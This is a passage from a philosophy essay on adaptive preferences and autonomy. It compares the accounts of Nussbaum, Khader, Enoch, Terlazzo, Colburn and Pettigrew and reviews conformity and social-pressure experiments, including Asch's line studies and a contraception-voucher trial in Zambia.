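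Baber thinks Nussbaum misdescribes Vasanti. In Baber's view, Vasanti was choosing between a home with beatings and the street without them, and she sensibly chose the home. Baber also dislikes Nussbaum's remark that Vasanti was in a "slumberous state" before she learned about her rights. Stoljar agrees that such labels are misleading and best avoided, but replies that a choice can be rational without being autonomous. Nussbaum's policy does not depend on the remark, because Vasanti ought to have somewhere safe to live even if she understood her situation perfectly.

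Nussbaum's list is also less intrusive than it first appears, because it covers what people are able to do and leaves them free not to do it. Someone with plenty of food can still fast. A government that followed the list would make sure Ruth could take a job but would not object if she turned one down. However, it would spend money on things some people had not asked for, and they might reasonably ask why.

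### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, who works on the ethics of development aid, defines adaptive preferences by their conflict with a person's well-being. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her definition has three parts. The preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing. The person must have formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing. And we must believe that she might change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

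The woman who goes hungry so that her husband can overeat probably meets all three conditions. C doesn't, because a person can flourish at home, even though her preference is adaptive in Elster's sense. Khader's definition is therefore much narrower than Elster's in one respect, but it is wider in another, because it doesn't require the change to be unconscious or irrational, or the person to have ever wanted anything else.

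Khader deliberately leaves autonomy out of the definition, partly because people with such preferences may have reflected on them a good deal. She describes an elderly Javanese woman whose elders had told her as a child that women should discipline themselves because they were superior to men, who could not. A woman like this may go without food out of religious conviction and be able to explain exactly why. Khader thinks she would qualify as autonomous under a theory based on critical reflection, even though she is malnourished.

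Khader also worries about how officials would treat women they considered non-autonomous. Liberals normally object to coercion because it overrides autonomous choices, so they might have no objection to coercing these women. She imagines a government that refuses poor women health care until they stop starving themselves for their male relatives. She also thinks an agency that attributes a woman's choice to a faulty mind may overlook her motives. Some women who choose genital cutting for their daughters, for example, do it so that the girls will be able to marry. An agency that knew this might try to improve the girls' marriage prospects, whereas one that didn't would probably run a course in critical thinking.

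Stoljar replies that even if a person's choice is not autonomous, that does not make it permissible for others to coerce her. Even if a Jehovah's Witness came to refuse blood transfusions through indoctrination, it would be wrong to force her to change her beliefs. Withholding health care from hungry women to promote their autonomy would also be self-defeating, because it would take away some of the little control they have. Stoljar seems right about coercion, but an aid worker who has decided that a woman's choices are not really hers may still listen to her less carefully. This is a reason to be cautious about making that judgment, even when it is correct.

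Khader and Stoljar also disagree about whether a moral standard for autonomy must apply to what people choose. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of morally acceptable options. Khader takes this to mean that each autonomous choice must be consistent with the person's flourishing, and objects that it would make bullfighters non-autonomous because their job is dangerous. Stoljar answers that Raz's condition applies to the range of options a person has. On this reading, a man who could have been a teacher or a baker and becomes a bullfighter chooses autonomously, even if he chooses badly. Vasanti's only alternative was destitution, so she fails the condition whatever she chooses.

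On Raz's view, then, people can lack autonomy because of their circumstances alone. Khader (2020) criticises theories of this kind for implying that having to resist or negotiate with an unjust order is itself evidence of compromised autonomy. Suppose Ruth spends a year persuading her mother-in-law to accept two afternoons a week at the clinic. She would not have had to do this in a fairer town, but she directed much of the year herself, so it would be odd to describe it only as a loss of self-direction.

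### Does it matter that the preference is adaptive?

Once Khader has said that a preference conflicts with basic flourishing, it is unclear what the word "adaptive" adds. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that it explains nothing. We can already say whether satisfying a preference would benefit a person if we know what is good for her, and if we don't, finding out that she adapted will not tell us.

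B and C both prefer to stay at home, but only C adapted. If life at home is good for both of them, it is no worse for C because she once wanted something else. Similarly, if one woman goes hungry because she grew used to it and another because she has always liked the idea, hunger damages their health in the same way, so adaptation does not explain the harm to the first woman.

Dorsey's view is persuasive about harm, although some people will resist it because they think a person's good consists in getting what she autonomously wants. They would need to know how C's preference arose before saying what is good for her. Even if Dorsey is right, C's history is still a reason to ask her about her preference.

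Dorsey's argument also leaves open whether C's preference is her own. She might be flourishing at home with a preference that other people gave her, or be miserable in a career that she chose entirely for herself. A person can have either well-being or autonomy alone, so a theory of one will not settle questions about the other.

### When disabled people say that they are content

Philosophers who judge preferences by well-being have to know what makes a life go badly. Disability is harder to judge than hunger, because many people with disabilities say their lives go well, and many people without disabilities find this hard to believe.

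Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999), in *The Disability Paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Interviewees, including those who rated their lives as poor, tended to connect quality of life with a balance between body, mind and spirit and with how well they got on with the people around them. The figure seriously undermines the assumption that such lives must be miserable. But nearly half the group did not give a favourable rating, and we cannot tell from the interviews alone how much of that was due to impairment and how much to lack of money, inaccessible buildings or other people.

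One could dismiss the favourable ratings by saying that the respondents had adapted. There is good evidence that people adapt to disability, and the colostomy patients Railton discusses are an example. In *Happily Hopeless*, Dylan Smith and colleagues (2009) followed such patients for six months after their operations and found that only those with permanent colostomies became more satisfied. This is probably because people who expect to get their old life back put off getting used to the new one.

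But the permanent patients' satisfaction may have been genuine. Calling them "adapted" explains how they came to be satisfied, but it gives no reason to think they were wrong about how satisfied they were, or that someone who has never had a colostomy would judge better.

Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that people are far too ready to attribute disabled people's satisfaction to adaptation. Suppose a deaf woman says she is glad to be deaf, and a critic replies that her preference is adaptive. If "adaptive" means only that she came to like what she could not change, the same is true of most people's feelings about their height or their parents, and nobody discounts those. If it means that she came to like something bad for her, the critic has assumed what she denies. Her testimony was supposed to be evidence about whether deafness is bad, but he dismisses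 it because he already believes that it is.

Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any unpopular group. A gay man in a town that treats gay people badly may have a harder life than his neighbours. If he says he would not want to be straight, a critic could answer that he has adapted to his misfortune, but most people would now see that the neighbours' behaviour is the problem. Barnes's argument means that a critic needs evidence other than the satisfaction itself. It does not prove that no disability is bad for anyone, and some disabled people want a cure.

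Nussbaum and Khader might point out that a disabled man who cannot leave his flat lacks a basic capability, however cheerful he is about it. But he may lack it because the lift is broken. A list of what people ought to be able to do can show that someone should repair the lift without showing that the man is mistaken about how his life is going.

Jessica Begon argues in *Disability, rationality, and justice* that the label "adaptive" conflates two questions: whether a preference is a reliable guide to the person's interests, and whether it is a reliable guide to just policy. Suppose a wheelchair user says she doesn't mind that the town hall has no ramp, because she finds council meetings boring. She may be right about her interests, but the council would still be wrong to cite her indifference as a reason not to build the ramp, since she is entitled to get in whether or not she wants to.

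Begon calls a preference that misleads about a person's interests a well-being adaptive preference, and one that misleads about policy a justice adaptive preference. She considers both non-autonomous but only the first irrational. A government can therefore decline to base its policy on someone's contentment without calling her irrational. This would help Ruth too, because the town could stop penalising wives who work without anyone having to prove that she is unhappy.

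The separation seems right, and it makes the usual diagnosis much less insulting. It is less clear why every adaptive preference should count as non-autonomous, since the wheelchair user might find council meetings just as boring if the building had a ramp.

### Two cases against judging by content

Enoch rejects the view that content decides whether a preference is autonomous, though he does not object to using moral standards. In the first of his two counterexamples, someone wants something bad, and other people use unjust means to make her want something better. For example, reformers might kidnap the deferential wife and work on her for months until she wants an equal marriage. Nobody could object to her new preference itself, but it still seems less than fully hers because her captors instilled it.

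This case is also a problem for Babbitt. The wife has had her conversion, and servility no longer defines her sense of self. If that were enough for autonomy, the reformers would have made her autonomous. Babbitt would presumably say that how a conversion comes about also matters, but that would mean good content alone does not make a person autonomous.

A defender of content-based accounts can accept this and retreat to the weaker claim that good content does not guarantee autonomy but some bad content always rules it out. Enoch's second case challenges that claim. He imagines a woman who eats too little so that her husband can have more, in a place where hardly anyone does this and no gender norm encourages it. She does it purely out of love, and she fully identifies with that love. Enoch does not think her situation is ideal, but he sees no failure of autonomy in it. He thinks that for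 any other preference, too, one could describe circumstances in which it would be autonomous.

A defender might answer that the two hungry women don't really want the same thing. The one in the patriarchal village may want to eat less because she thinks a woman counts for less, while the other does not think this. Hill could then say that only the first woman's preference has bad content. This reply is reasonable and saves the account from the example as Enoch describes it. But it does not cover a village woman who has never thought that she counts for less, and who goes hungry because she too loves her husband, in the way everyone around her taught her a wife should.

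Enoch suspects that the content of the village woman's preference was never enough on its own to make the original example persuasive. People who find her preference troubling already know that she grew up in a strongly patriarchal society, and he thinks the example persuades them mostly because they know this.

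## Does an unjust origin make a preference inauthentic?

Enoch judges the village woman's preference by how she came to have it. On his view, a preference has an autonomy deficit if injustice towards its holder shaped it "in the appropriate way". The village routinely violates the woman's rights, and she wants to eat less because she grew up under that treatment.

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) also looks at origins to explain a milder case. Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House takes the leg if there is chicken and sits in the draught if there is one. If a man in a fairly equal society decided, after thinking it over, to live like that, people might find him strange or even admirable, but they would not doubt that the choice was his. So whatever is wrong with the Angel's preferences must lie in how she came to have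 them.

### Why injustice?

An outside cause alone cannot make a preference inauthentic, since everyone's preferences have outside causes. Enoch doubts that we could solve the problem by listing the causes that spoil a preference, such as coercion and manipulation, and counting all other preferences as the person's own. Someone can be deeply oppressed even though nobody has ever threatened or tricked her. Coercion is also hard to define without deciding what people are entitled to, so the list would depend on moral standards anyway. And the list would not explain what its items have in common.

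The injustice of a preference's origin might explain why it is inauthentic. Enoch thinks of an autonomous person as the author of her own life story. A woman who acts on a want that her oppressors' treatment gave her is more like "a pawn in someone else's game", because they are directing her life through her wants. Enoch thinks her life clearly becomes no more self-directed each time she passes her food to her husband. She may feel no distance from the want and approve of it however long she reflects, but her approval may only indicate how deep the oppression goes.

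Under this test, a preference may not be fully a person's own even if she can explain it well. Khader's elderly Javanese woman can explain exactly why she fasts. But if her elders' teaching was part of an unjust order, her fasting is less than fully hers on this view, even if she says she agrees with the teaching.

Enoch accepts that preferences can fall short in ways the test does not cover, and he does not offer it as a definition of autonomy. Suppose a poor man has come to want very little. If his poverty was an injustice and led him to want so little, his preference has a deficit. If his poverty was nobody's fault, but he wishes he could still want more, his preference has the kind of deficit Frankfurt described. If neither is true, his modest wants may be entirely his own, even if his life could be better.

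### The robbed fox and the piano

The grapes in the fable are too high for the fox to reach, and he talks himself out of wanting them for a poor reason. His preference still has no deficit on the injustice test, because nobody wronged him. Enoch then changes the story so that the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily get them, but Aesop takes them away to have material for a fable. If the fox now comes to prefer going without grapes, that preference does have a deficit, even if everything in his head is the same as before.

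Enoch imagines another case, in which someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with little besides a piano. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping is part of the history of this preference, yet the preference seems to be his own. He explains that an injustice somewhere in the history is not enough to make a preference inauthentic. The preference must also be sensitive to the circumstances being unjust, and his love of the piano did not depend on the injustice of his imprisonment. He admits that this does not make things fully clear, and relies on our often being able to recognise an odd causal chain.

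Imagining the same circumstances without the wrong makes the idea more precise, but it doesn't distinguish the pianist from the robbed fox. If health officials had lawfully quarantined the pianist in that room for as long, he would probably have come to love the piano anyway. If a storm had blown the vine out of the fox's reach, he would have gone off grapes just as quickly. The injustice made no difference in either case, so by this test the fox's preference should be as good as the pianist's.

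It may work better to ask what the person has stopped wanting. Aesop's fox no longer wants the grapes he cannot have, while the kidnapped man still wants the freedom his kidnapper took. If the man had come to prefer a locked room to a walk in the park, he would be much more like the fox. Enoch does not put it this way, but the distinction fits both of his verdicts. It also fits the village woman, who no longer wants the fair share of food that her community denies her.

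The injustice must typically be done to the person who holds the preference. A boy in Ruth's town might want to be a doctor partly because his teachers ignored the girls and encouraged him. The teachers wronged the girls, not him, so his ambition has no deficit on this account. A wrong can count even if it was justified on balance. Suppose a council has only hours to build a flood bank and takes a farmer's field without paying for it. The council may have been right, but if the farmer later persuades himself that he never liked farming, his new preference would still have a deficit.

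### How large is the deficit, and can it be undone?

Autonomy comes in degrees. According to Enoch, an injustice makes a preference less autonomous, other things being equal, the more serious it was and the more it contributed to the preference compared with other causes. A more serious injustice may contribute less. Suppose one woman lives under a law that bars wives from most jobs, but stays at home mainly because she loves being with small children. Another never wanted a career, mainly because her parents unfairly sent only her brother to a good school.

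Suppose the law scores 8 for seriousness and accounts for 20% of the first woman's preference, while the schooling scores 3 and accounts for 70% of the second woman's. Multiplying gives 1.6 and 2.1, so the second woman has the larger deficit. But someone who thinks grave injustices matter disproportionately might square the seriousness first, which gives 12.8 and 6.3 and reverses the order. Enoch proposes no formula, so we can rank two preferences on his account only when one is at least as bad in both respects.

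A preference may also have two causes, an injustice and something else, either of which would have been enough to produce it. He thinks such a preference may still be autonomous. This could apply to a woman like B, if she would have liked being at home in any town.

A reader with a demanding theory of justice might conclude that injustice has shaped nearly everyone's preferences, so hardly anyone's are fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this as a sad possibility and says it is a worry about politics, not his theory. That seems fair up to a point, but Ruth's friend wants to know whether Ruth's case differs from other people's. If everyone's preferences fall short of full autonomy, the friend can distinguish Ruth's case only by how far hers fall short, which is the hardest part to judge.

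Enoch thinks a person can overcome such a deficit by endorsing the preference later, perhaps once she understands what was wrong with its history and wants it anyway. C might learn why she gave up on the clinic, be angry about it, and still decide that she wants to be at home. But the motives behind her endorsement must not have a deficit themselves, or the village woman could repair her preference just by approving of it. So C has to judge her preference by values that the town did less to shape, and someone who grew up in a thoroughly unjust place may have few of these. Enoch says the process needs much more explanation than he gives.

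### Were there good alternatives?

Enoch says he is following the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo, who also applies moral standards to how a preference formed. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), Terlazzo applies these standards to the options available to a person, not to the option she ends up preferring. In *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo holds that a preference is autonomous only if the person developing it was exposed to alternatives that were "both live and valuable". A woman can therefore autonomously prefer that her husband make all the family's decisions, if she formed that preference when something better was a real possibility for her.

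Terlazzo thinks this shows respect, because it allows that any preference could be somebody's own. She also thinks others should respect the preferences adults already have, including adaptive ones, but make sure that children do not form adaptive preferences. In Ruth's town, that might mean leaving Ruth alone and inviting a nurse who is also a wife and mother to speak at the school.

A girl who grows up on a remote island where fishing is the only work may come to want no other work. If nobody has wronged her, she has no deficit on Enoch's test, but she probably has one on Terlazzo's. Now suppose a university unjustly rejects a student, who then loses interest in it. If she has offers from nine others that are just as good, she has at least a small deficit on Enoch's test and probably none on Terlazzo's.

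The kidnapped pianist is a problem for a test based on options, because he had few options besides playing the piano. The test would require us to doubt his love of playing, at least until he was free to do other things and kept playing. On the other hand, Ruth's friend could more easily find out which jobs were open to wives twenty years ago than settle whether the town was unjust and how much that injustice had influenced Ruth.

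### Does the explanation have to stay hidden?

The philosopher Ben Colburn is concerned with what a person can know about her own preferences. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. People are not deciding for themselves when the influence on them is covert, meaning that it could not explain their preference if they knew about it. His example is a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, too fast for anyone to notice. In the interval people want ice cream, and they suppose that this is because ice cream is nice. (The example comes from a famous report by a marketing researcher, who later admitted faking the evidence.)

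Suppose someone tells a woman in the audience about the adverts. According to Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, she may stop wanting ice cream, or she may still want it for reasons of her own, in which case the adverts no longer explain her desire. Or she may be left with a craving she wishes she could shake off. But she will not go on sincerely wanting ice cream just because of the adverts. Colburn calls a preference authentic if it has no covert explanation.

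This explains what Elster found suspicious about the fox, who cannot believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. It also explains why character planning is different, because someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have knows what she is doing. Colburn describes a woman who responds to sexism at work by giving up her ambition to run the company, and now sincerely prefers a less powerful job. On his account, her preference is inauthentic if she thinks she just lost interest in power and could not go on thinking so if she knew the real reason.

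Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that none of this shows that anything is wrong with such preferences. He suspects that Colburn confuses the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it. He also distinguishes what first produced a preference from what sustains it. The adverts made the woman in the cinema want ice cream, but she may keep wanting it because the evening is hot and she likes vanilla. Learning about the adverts does not make those bad reasons. Bruckner would be satisfied if she still accepted the preference after reflecting on its content and how it formed.

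That seems right about ice cream, where the hidden cause does no damage, but less so when the same influence has also limited the reasons a person can think of. A bigger gap in Colburn's test is that it does not cover pressure the person is aware of. The wife discussed earlier taught herself to be content because her husband beat her whenever she looked unhappy. She knows why she did it, so nothing is covert and her contentment counts as authentic. Colburn acknowledges that openly adjusting one's wants may still be problematic where the limits on a person are unjust, but he says that this concern is not directly about authenticity. His position is consistent, but Ruth's friend would need another theory for every case of open pressure.

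### Two objections to the injustice test

Pettigrew's first objection concerns a gay man in a severely homophobic society. He has always liked to fix his problems by himself. But strangers attack him in the street, the police intimidate him, his job is insecure, and he realizes he can't change any of this alone. He joins a group of activists. He dislikes their commitment to doing everything together, but reminds himself that it is his only route to a better life.

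Over the years he comes to value the shared work, until it gives his life much of its meaning. Even if he could now end the persecution single-handed, he would rather end it with his friends. His preference is adaptive because he formed it when an injustice directed at him had made individual success unavailable. He therefore seems to meet Enoch's conditions for a deficit. But Pettigrew would hesitate to call his choices less than autonomous.

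A companion case makes the same point about a whole upbringing. In an imagined society, people believe that boys are born wise, so nobody ever criticises or restrains them. Parents raise girls much as sensible parents today would, with plenty of freedom but with criticism and sanctions for selfishness, cruelty and violence. The men end up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The women's values are a product of the society's insulting assumption that women lack an innate moral sense, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their preferences lack any autonomy.

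Enoch could try to handle both cases with the words "in the appropriate way". The activist might have come to value working together just as much if he had spent ten years building flood defences with his neighbours. He has also not accepted what his persecutors did to him, since he still wants to walk home safely. Good parenting shaped the women's values, and the insulting theory behind it was only the reason they received it. Or Enoch could say that the activist has long since made his preference his own.

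These replies are reasonable, but they depend heavily on the phrase "in the appropriate way", which nobody has properly defined. If we decide whether an injustice worked in the appropriate way by asking whether the resulting preference seems to be the person's own, we cannot use that test to find out whether the preference is the person's own.

Pettigrew's second objection is that the test may be circular. In another imagined society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, and the roles open to men reward looking after one's own interests. Women grow up somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more self-centred, though neither to an extreme, and everyone gets the sort of life they want.

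To know whether this society is oppressive, it seems we need to know whether the preferences it satisfies are authentic. It looks fair if it gives people what they authentically want, but sinister if it first trained them to want what it planned to give them. But on Enoch's account, whether these preferences are authentic depends on whether the society that shaped them is oppressive. We could consistently say that the society is just and the preferences are authentic, or that the society is unjust and the preferences are inauthentic, and nothing in the example favours either answer. Pettigrew worries that there may be no truth about which answer is right, rather than a truth that is hard to discover.

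Enoch anticipated part of this problem. He says that the injustice cannot consist in the same attack on autonomy that it is supposed to explain, although an earlier attack on a person's autonomy can explain a later deficit. He also thinks that we can usually rely on clear injustices without a complete theory of justice. This answers the objection in most real societies. If employers turn away a woman in the imagined society who would rather pursue her own interests, or her neighbours threaten her, they wrong her whatever the other women want, so the reasoning is no longer circular.

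The objection still applies if the society shapes everyone's wants so thoroughly that no woman ever tries to take a role closed to her, and so none is ever turned away. One might say that reserving certain roles for one sex is unjust regardless of what people want. If that is right, we can call the arrangement unjust without asking whose preferences are authentic, but the women might reasonably ask what they have lost.

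### Pettigrew's own proposal

In his essay on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew proposes that whether a preference formed under unjust pressure can support valid consent depends on how it formed. The host who gives away her ornament had a family that punished her for wanting things for herself. She may have become sincerely generous because that was safest. Someone who only pretends to have the required wants may slip up one day and be caught, a risk that someone who really has them does not face.

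In a second case, a patient has an illness that will leave her unable to work. She agrees to an experimental operation that may cure her or kill her. She has learned from novels, films, politicians, teachers and her parents that only productive lives are valuable, and that only the kind of work she is about to lose counts as productive. Nobody threatens her. Because she has hardly met any other view, she has come to believe that a life without such work is worthless, and that belief has turned into a preference. Pettigrew thinks her consent may not be completely effective either.

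Another example is Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt gives in and has a child, still not wanting one. But raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Make-believe games that once looked dull and repetitive now seem to be part of forming a bond, and correcting the child, which once looked authoritarian, now looks like helping someone work out who they want to be. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks that consent will be fully effective, even though injustice led to the preference behind it.

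He attributes the difference to attention, an idea he borrows from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Murdoch described a woman, M, who thinks her son's wife is good-hearted but unpolished. By looking again and reflecting more carefully, M comes to see her daughter-in-law as "not vulgar but refreshingly simple". Holt likewise came to value parenthood by paying attention to a child, not to the penalties for childlessness.

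Pettigrew explains why this matters in terms of the room and resources people have to make up their own minds. The threat of punishment left the host little room to decide what to want. The patient had room but lacked the resources, because she had no access to other ways of thinking. Holt's society and partner unjustly forced Holt into contact with a child, but then left Holt to form a view of it. This also seems to explain the case of the pianist, whose kidnapper locked him in with a piano but did not care whether he liked it.

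The explanation may cover more cases than Pettigrew applies it to. He considers only pressure that is both social and unjust, and sets aside why it must be both. But if the patient's consent is undermined because she lacks other ideas, a patient on an isolated island might lack them just as badly without anyone having wronged her. One would then need either a separate reason to care about injustice or a view closer to Terlazzo's.

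### Could contact produce attachment to an abuser?

People can also become attached to someone who mistreats them, often through close contact. Suppose a woman's family presses her to marry a violent man, and two years later she says she has come to see his good side and wants to stay. Her story sounds like Holt's, but it would be alarming if the same reason made her preference count as her own.

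Pettigrew could answer that contact is not enough. The wife may watch her husband closely, but mostly for signs that he is about to lose his temper, and she may have learned to love him because he is less dangerous when she does, which is the host's mechanism. If he has also cut her off from her friends, she lacks other views of the marriage, as the patient lacked other views of work. In both respects she is less free than Holt was to make up her own mind.

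This is a good answer, but it makes Holt's case look less clear too. Holt's society still punishes childlessness, and a parent who regrets having a child cannot easily give the child up. Holt therefore had strong reasons to find make-believe rewarding, whatever it was really like. Holt's approval of the change does little to settle the question, because, as Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, people's preferences about what to prefer often change too when they become parents. An observer would have to judge from details, such as whether Holt can still say what is tedious about raising a child, whereas the abused wife may be unable to admit any fault in her husband.

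There are harder cases between these two. After years of conversation, a prisoner might grow fond of a captor who is gentle, gives her plenty of books and never asks for affection. By Pettigrew's standard, the fondness could be her own. Perhaps it is, but it would still be outrageous for him to cite it as a reason to keep her imprisoned.

Enoch might accept the verdict on Holt. He could say that injustice only brought Holt and the child together, as it brought the prisoner and the piano together, and that the child then changed what Holt wanted. But Holt is a harder case for him than the prisoner. Holt's society made a childless life hard, and Holt stopped wanting one, just as the fox stopped wanting the grapes that Aesop took. If the robbed fox has a deficit and Holt does not, the difference must lie in how each of them changed, as Pettigrew proposes.

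### The women who turn down the clinic

A's preference has not changed, so the tests are not needed to explain why she declines. D needs to see the rota. B and C both sincerely prefer home, and two more women help to separate the theories. As a girl, E was beaten whenever she talked about having a job, and she came to want only a home because wanting anything else was dangerous. F worked at the clinic until her relatives bullied her into leaving. She resented it, but after a year of looking after her children she came to enjoy their company in a way she had not expected, and she would now stay at home even if everyone approved of her going back to work.

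The verdict on C depends on why she could not get a job. Employers may have refused to hire wives, or there may have been no work within reach for anyone.

| Woman | Enoch | Terlazzo | Colburn | Pettigrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, who always liked home | no deficit, if injustice did not shape this | deficit, if work was never a live option | authentic | no deficit |
| C, if employers refused wives | deficit | deficit, unless she had other good options | inauthentic, if the cause must stay hidden from her | unclear |
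| C, if there was no work for anyone | no deficit from injustice | deficit, unless she had other good options | inauthentic, if the cause must stay hidden from her | outside his question |
| E, beaten for her ambitions | deficit | deficit | authentic, if she knows why she changed | deficit |
| F, who came to love being at home | deficit, unless the cause was not "appropriate" or she has made it her own | probably no deficit, since she knew the job | authentic | no deficit |

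These are applications of the theories, since none of the four philosophers discusses the clinic. Pettigrew's column is unclear for C because he mentions coming to prefer what one can get among many mechanisms, but does not say whether this undermines consent. The answer might depend on whether she had any chance to think about working before she gave up on it.

The two versions of C may have identical thoughts and feelings, and only Enoch clearly treats them differently. Treating them differently seems right if the question is whether somebody has a complaint against the employers, but less obviously right if the question is whether C is living by her own commitments. Terlazzo's test can count against B because she grew up in a town with nothing else to offer a wife, even though she would have liked being at home anywhere. It seems better to treat her lack of options as a reason to doubt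 that her preference is authentic than as proof that it is inauthentic.

Ruth's relatives disapprove of her working, and some of them stop visiting, but they have not beaten her or barred her from working. On Enoch's test, her friend would have to decide whether this wrongs Ruth. Nobody is entitled to a sister-in-law's visits, but a town where wives lose company for working and husbands never do may still be treating wives unjustly. On Pettigrew's proposal, the friend would still need to know what the disapproval did to Ruth. She could start by asking what people said when Ruth, as a girl, told them what she wanted to be.

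## What happens when the pressure is removed?

Ruth's friend would have to rely on old memories to learn what people told Ruth as a girl. Researchers can sometimes test pressure more directly by removing it for some people, leaving it in place for others, and comparing what the two groups choose. If a lottery decides who goes into which group, the groups should be alike on average, so a difference in their choices probably comes from the pressure. Such experiments are good for finding people like A, who would take the job if nobody objected, but much worse for telling B from C, because both still decline when the pressure is removed.

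### Calling out the wrong line

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each subject sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch, and heard most of them give the same wrong answer before his own turn. People who judge such lines alone almost never get them wrong. On the rounds where the group was wrong, Asch's 123 subjects were wrong 36.8 per cent of the time, according to Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*.

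In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch described a version of his experiment in which one other person in the room answered correctly. Subjects with this ally made a quarter as many errors as those without one. Their errors rose sharply again if the ally later joined the majority, but if he left the room instead, some of the ally's influence lasted.

Asch also let some subjects write their answers down privately after hearing the group. They were wrong about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for subjects who answered aloud and 1 per cent for those who answered alone. Very roughly, two-thirds of the group's effect came from having to disagree in public, and the rest came from hearing the others, which presumably made some subjects doubt their own eyes. This fits Asch's interviews, in which some of those who yielded most said they had decided that they were wrong and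 the group was right. Others said they had not wanted to spoil the results, and privacy helps only these subjects.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people, mostly students, recruited on the University of Bern campus, and analysed the answers of 202. Each subject sat among five accomplices, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Subjects followed them in 33 per cent of those rounds. When the researchers paid another group one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the figure was 25 per cent. A franc is a small sum, so a larger one might have reduced the figure further. An earlier review of 44 close replications also found an average of 25 per cent.

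The same subjects then answered five political questions aloud. The accomplices said yes to some questions and no to others, as the researchers had assigned at random. On whether trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of subjects said yes when the accomplices did, compared with 29 per cent when the accomplices said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

We can't conclude from the experiment that the students hid their real opinions. Every subject heard a unanimous group, so we don't know what students would have said with no group, or whether 72 or 29 per cent is closer to it. Franzen and Mader also suspect that many had rarely thought about these questions, in which case they may have had no settled opinion to hide. An older study by Richard Crutchfield included people who answered alone. Only 19 per cent of them agreed that a society may suspend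 free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58 per cent of people who had first seen others agree. Crutchfield's subjects answered anonymously, so fear of embarrassment is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Franzen and Mader found no convincing link between yielding and intelligence, self-esteem or the need for approval. Only people who scored higher on openness to experience yielded less. This counts against assuming that people who give in must be weak or unintelligent, though some of the personality measures were very short. The subjects were also among strangers they never had to see again, whereas Ruth will be having Sunday lunch with her mother-in-law for years.

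### Hiding from the fund-raiser

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) studied a choice that cost people money, unlike a wrong answer about a line in Asch's experiments. They sent fund-raisers to 7,668 households in towns near Chicago to collect for either a respected local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

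People who enjoy giving would be expected to use the warning to be at home, while people who give because they hate saying no would be expected to go out or not answer the door. About 41 per cent of households opened the door without a warning, and the plain flyer cut that share by about a tenth but did not reduce giving. The flyer with the box reduced the share of households that gave by about 2 percentage points, from 7 per cent for the hospital and 5 per cent for the other charity. Nearly all of the lost gifts were $10 or less.

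There are other possible explanations. The flyer may have made the charities look second-rate, but then large gifts should have fallen too, and they did not. Or people may have wanted to give without spending time on a stranger, but only one household in the whole experiment posted a cheque or gave online.

The result for the hospital is less certain than the headline figures suggest. In the raw numbers, more households gave to it when they had the box (7.9 per cent) than when they had no warning (6.8 per cent). The fall appears only after adjusting for the days, towns and fund-raisers involved, and it is statistically significant for the two charities together but not for the hospital alone.

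DellaVigna and colleagues also fitted a model of people's motives to the results. They estimated that refusing a fund-raiser in person felt as bad as losing about $3.80 when the fund-raiser was collecting for the hospital, and about $1.40 when it was for the other charity. Suppose giving $5 to the hospital brings a man satisfaction worth $2. Giving leaves him $3 worse off and refusing leaves him $3.80 worse off, so he gives, but he would have been happier if nobody had knocked. By their estimate, half the donors were in his position.

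The man does care about the hospital, $2 worth, so his gift is partly his own idea and partly the fund-raiser's. He may also give generously to other charities he chose himself. The experiment measured how people respond to a stranger at the door, and doorstep gifts are a small part of most people's giving.

### A voucher her husband doesn't see

A wife can't avoid pressure from her husband by ticking a box, as a household can with a fund-raiser. In *Household Bargaining and Excess Fertility*, Ashraf, Field and Lee (2014) offered 749 married women in Lusaka, Zambia, a voucher for free and quick access to contraception at a local clinic. The voucher covered injections, which the clinic often lacked and which are easier to hide than pills. The researchers used a lottery to choose whether to give a woman the voucher in private or hand it to her husband in front of her and require both of them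 to sign.

Of the women who got the voucher alone, 53 per cent used it, compared with 43 per cent of those whose husbands were involved. About 24 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second received injections. The difference in injections was larger among women who wanted to put off having another child and thought their husbands wanted more children than they did. In that group, 28 per cent chose injections when they had the voucher alone, compared with about 15 per cent when their husbands had it.

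Comparing the groups does not show which women changed their behaviour, but the researchers could ask them. Among women who used a private voucher, 11 per cent admitted doing so without their husband's knowledge because he would have stopped them. Another 5 per cent seem to have misdescribed the offer to their husband to get his permission. Together these women account for most of the difference between the two groups. This is about as close as an experiment comes to identifying actual people like A.

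It is harder to tell why some women did not use a private voucher. About 85 per cent of the women in the study were already using some form of contraception when it began, so many probably had no need of another appointment. Not using the voucher therefore doesn't show that a woman had adapted to her husband's wishes.

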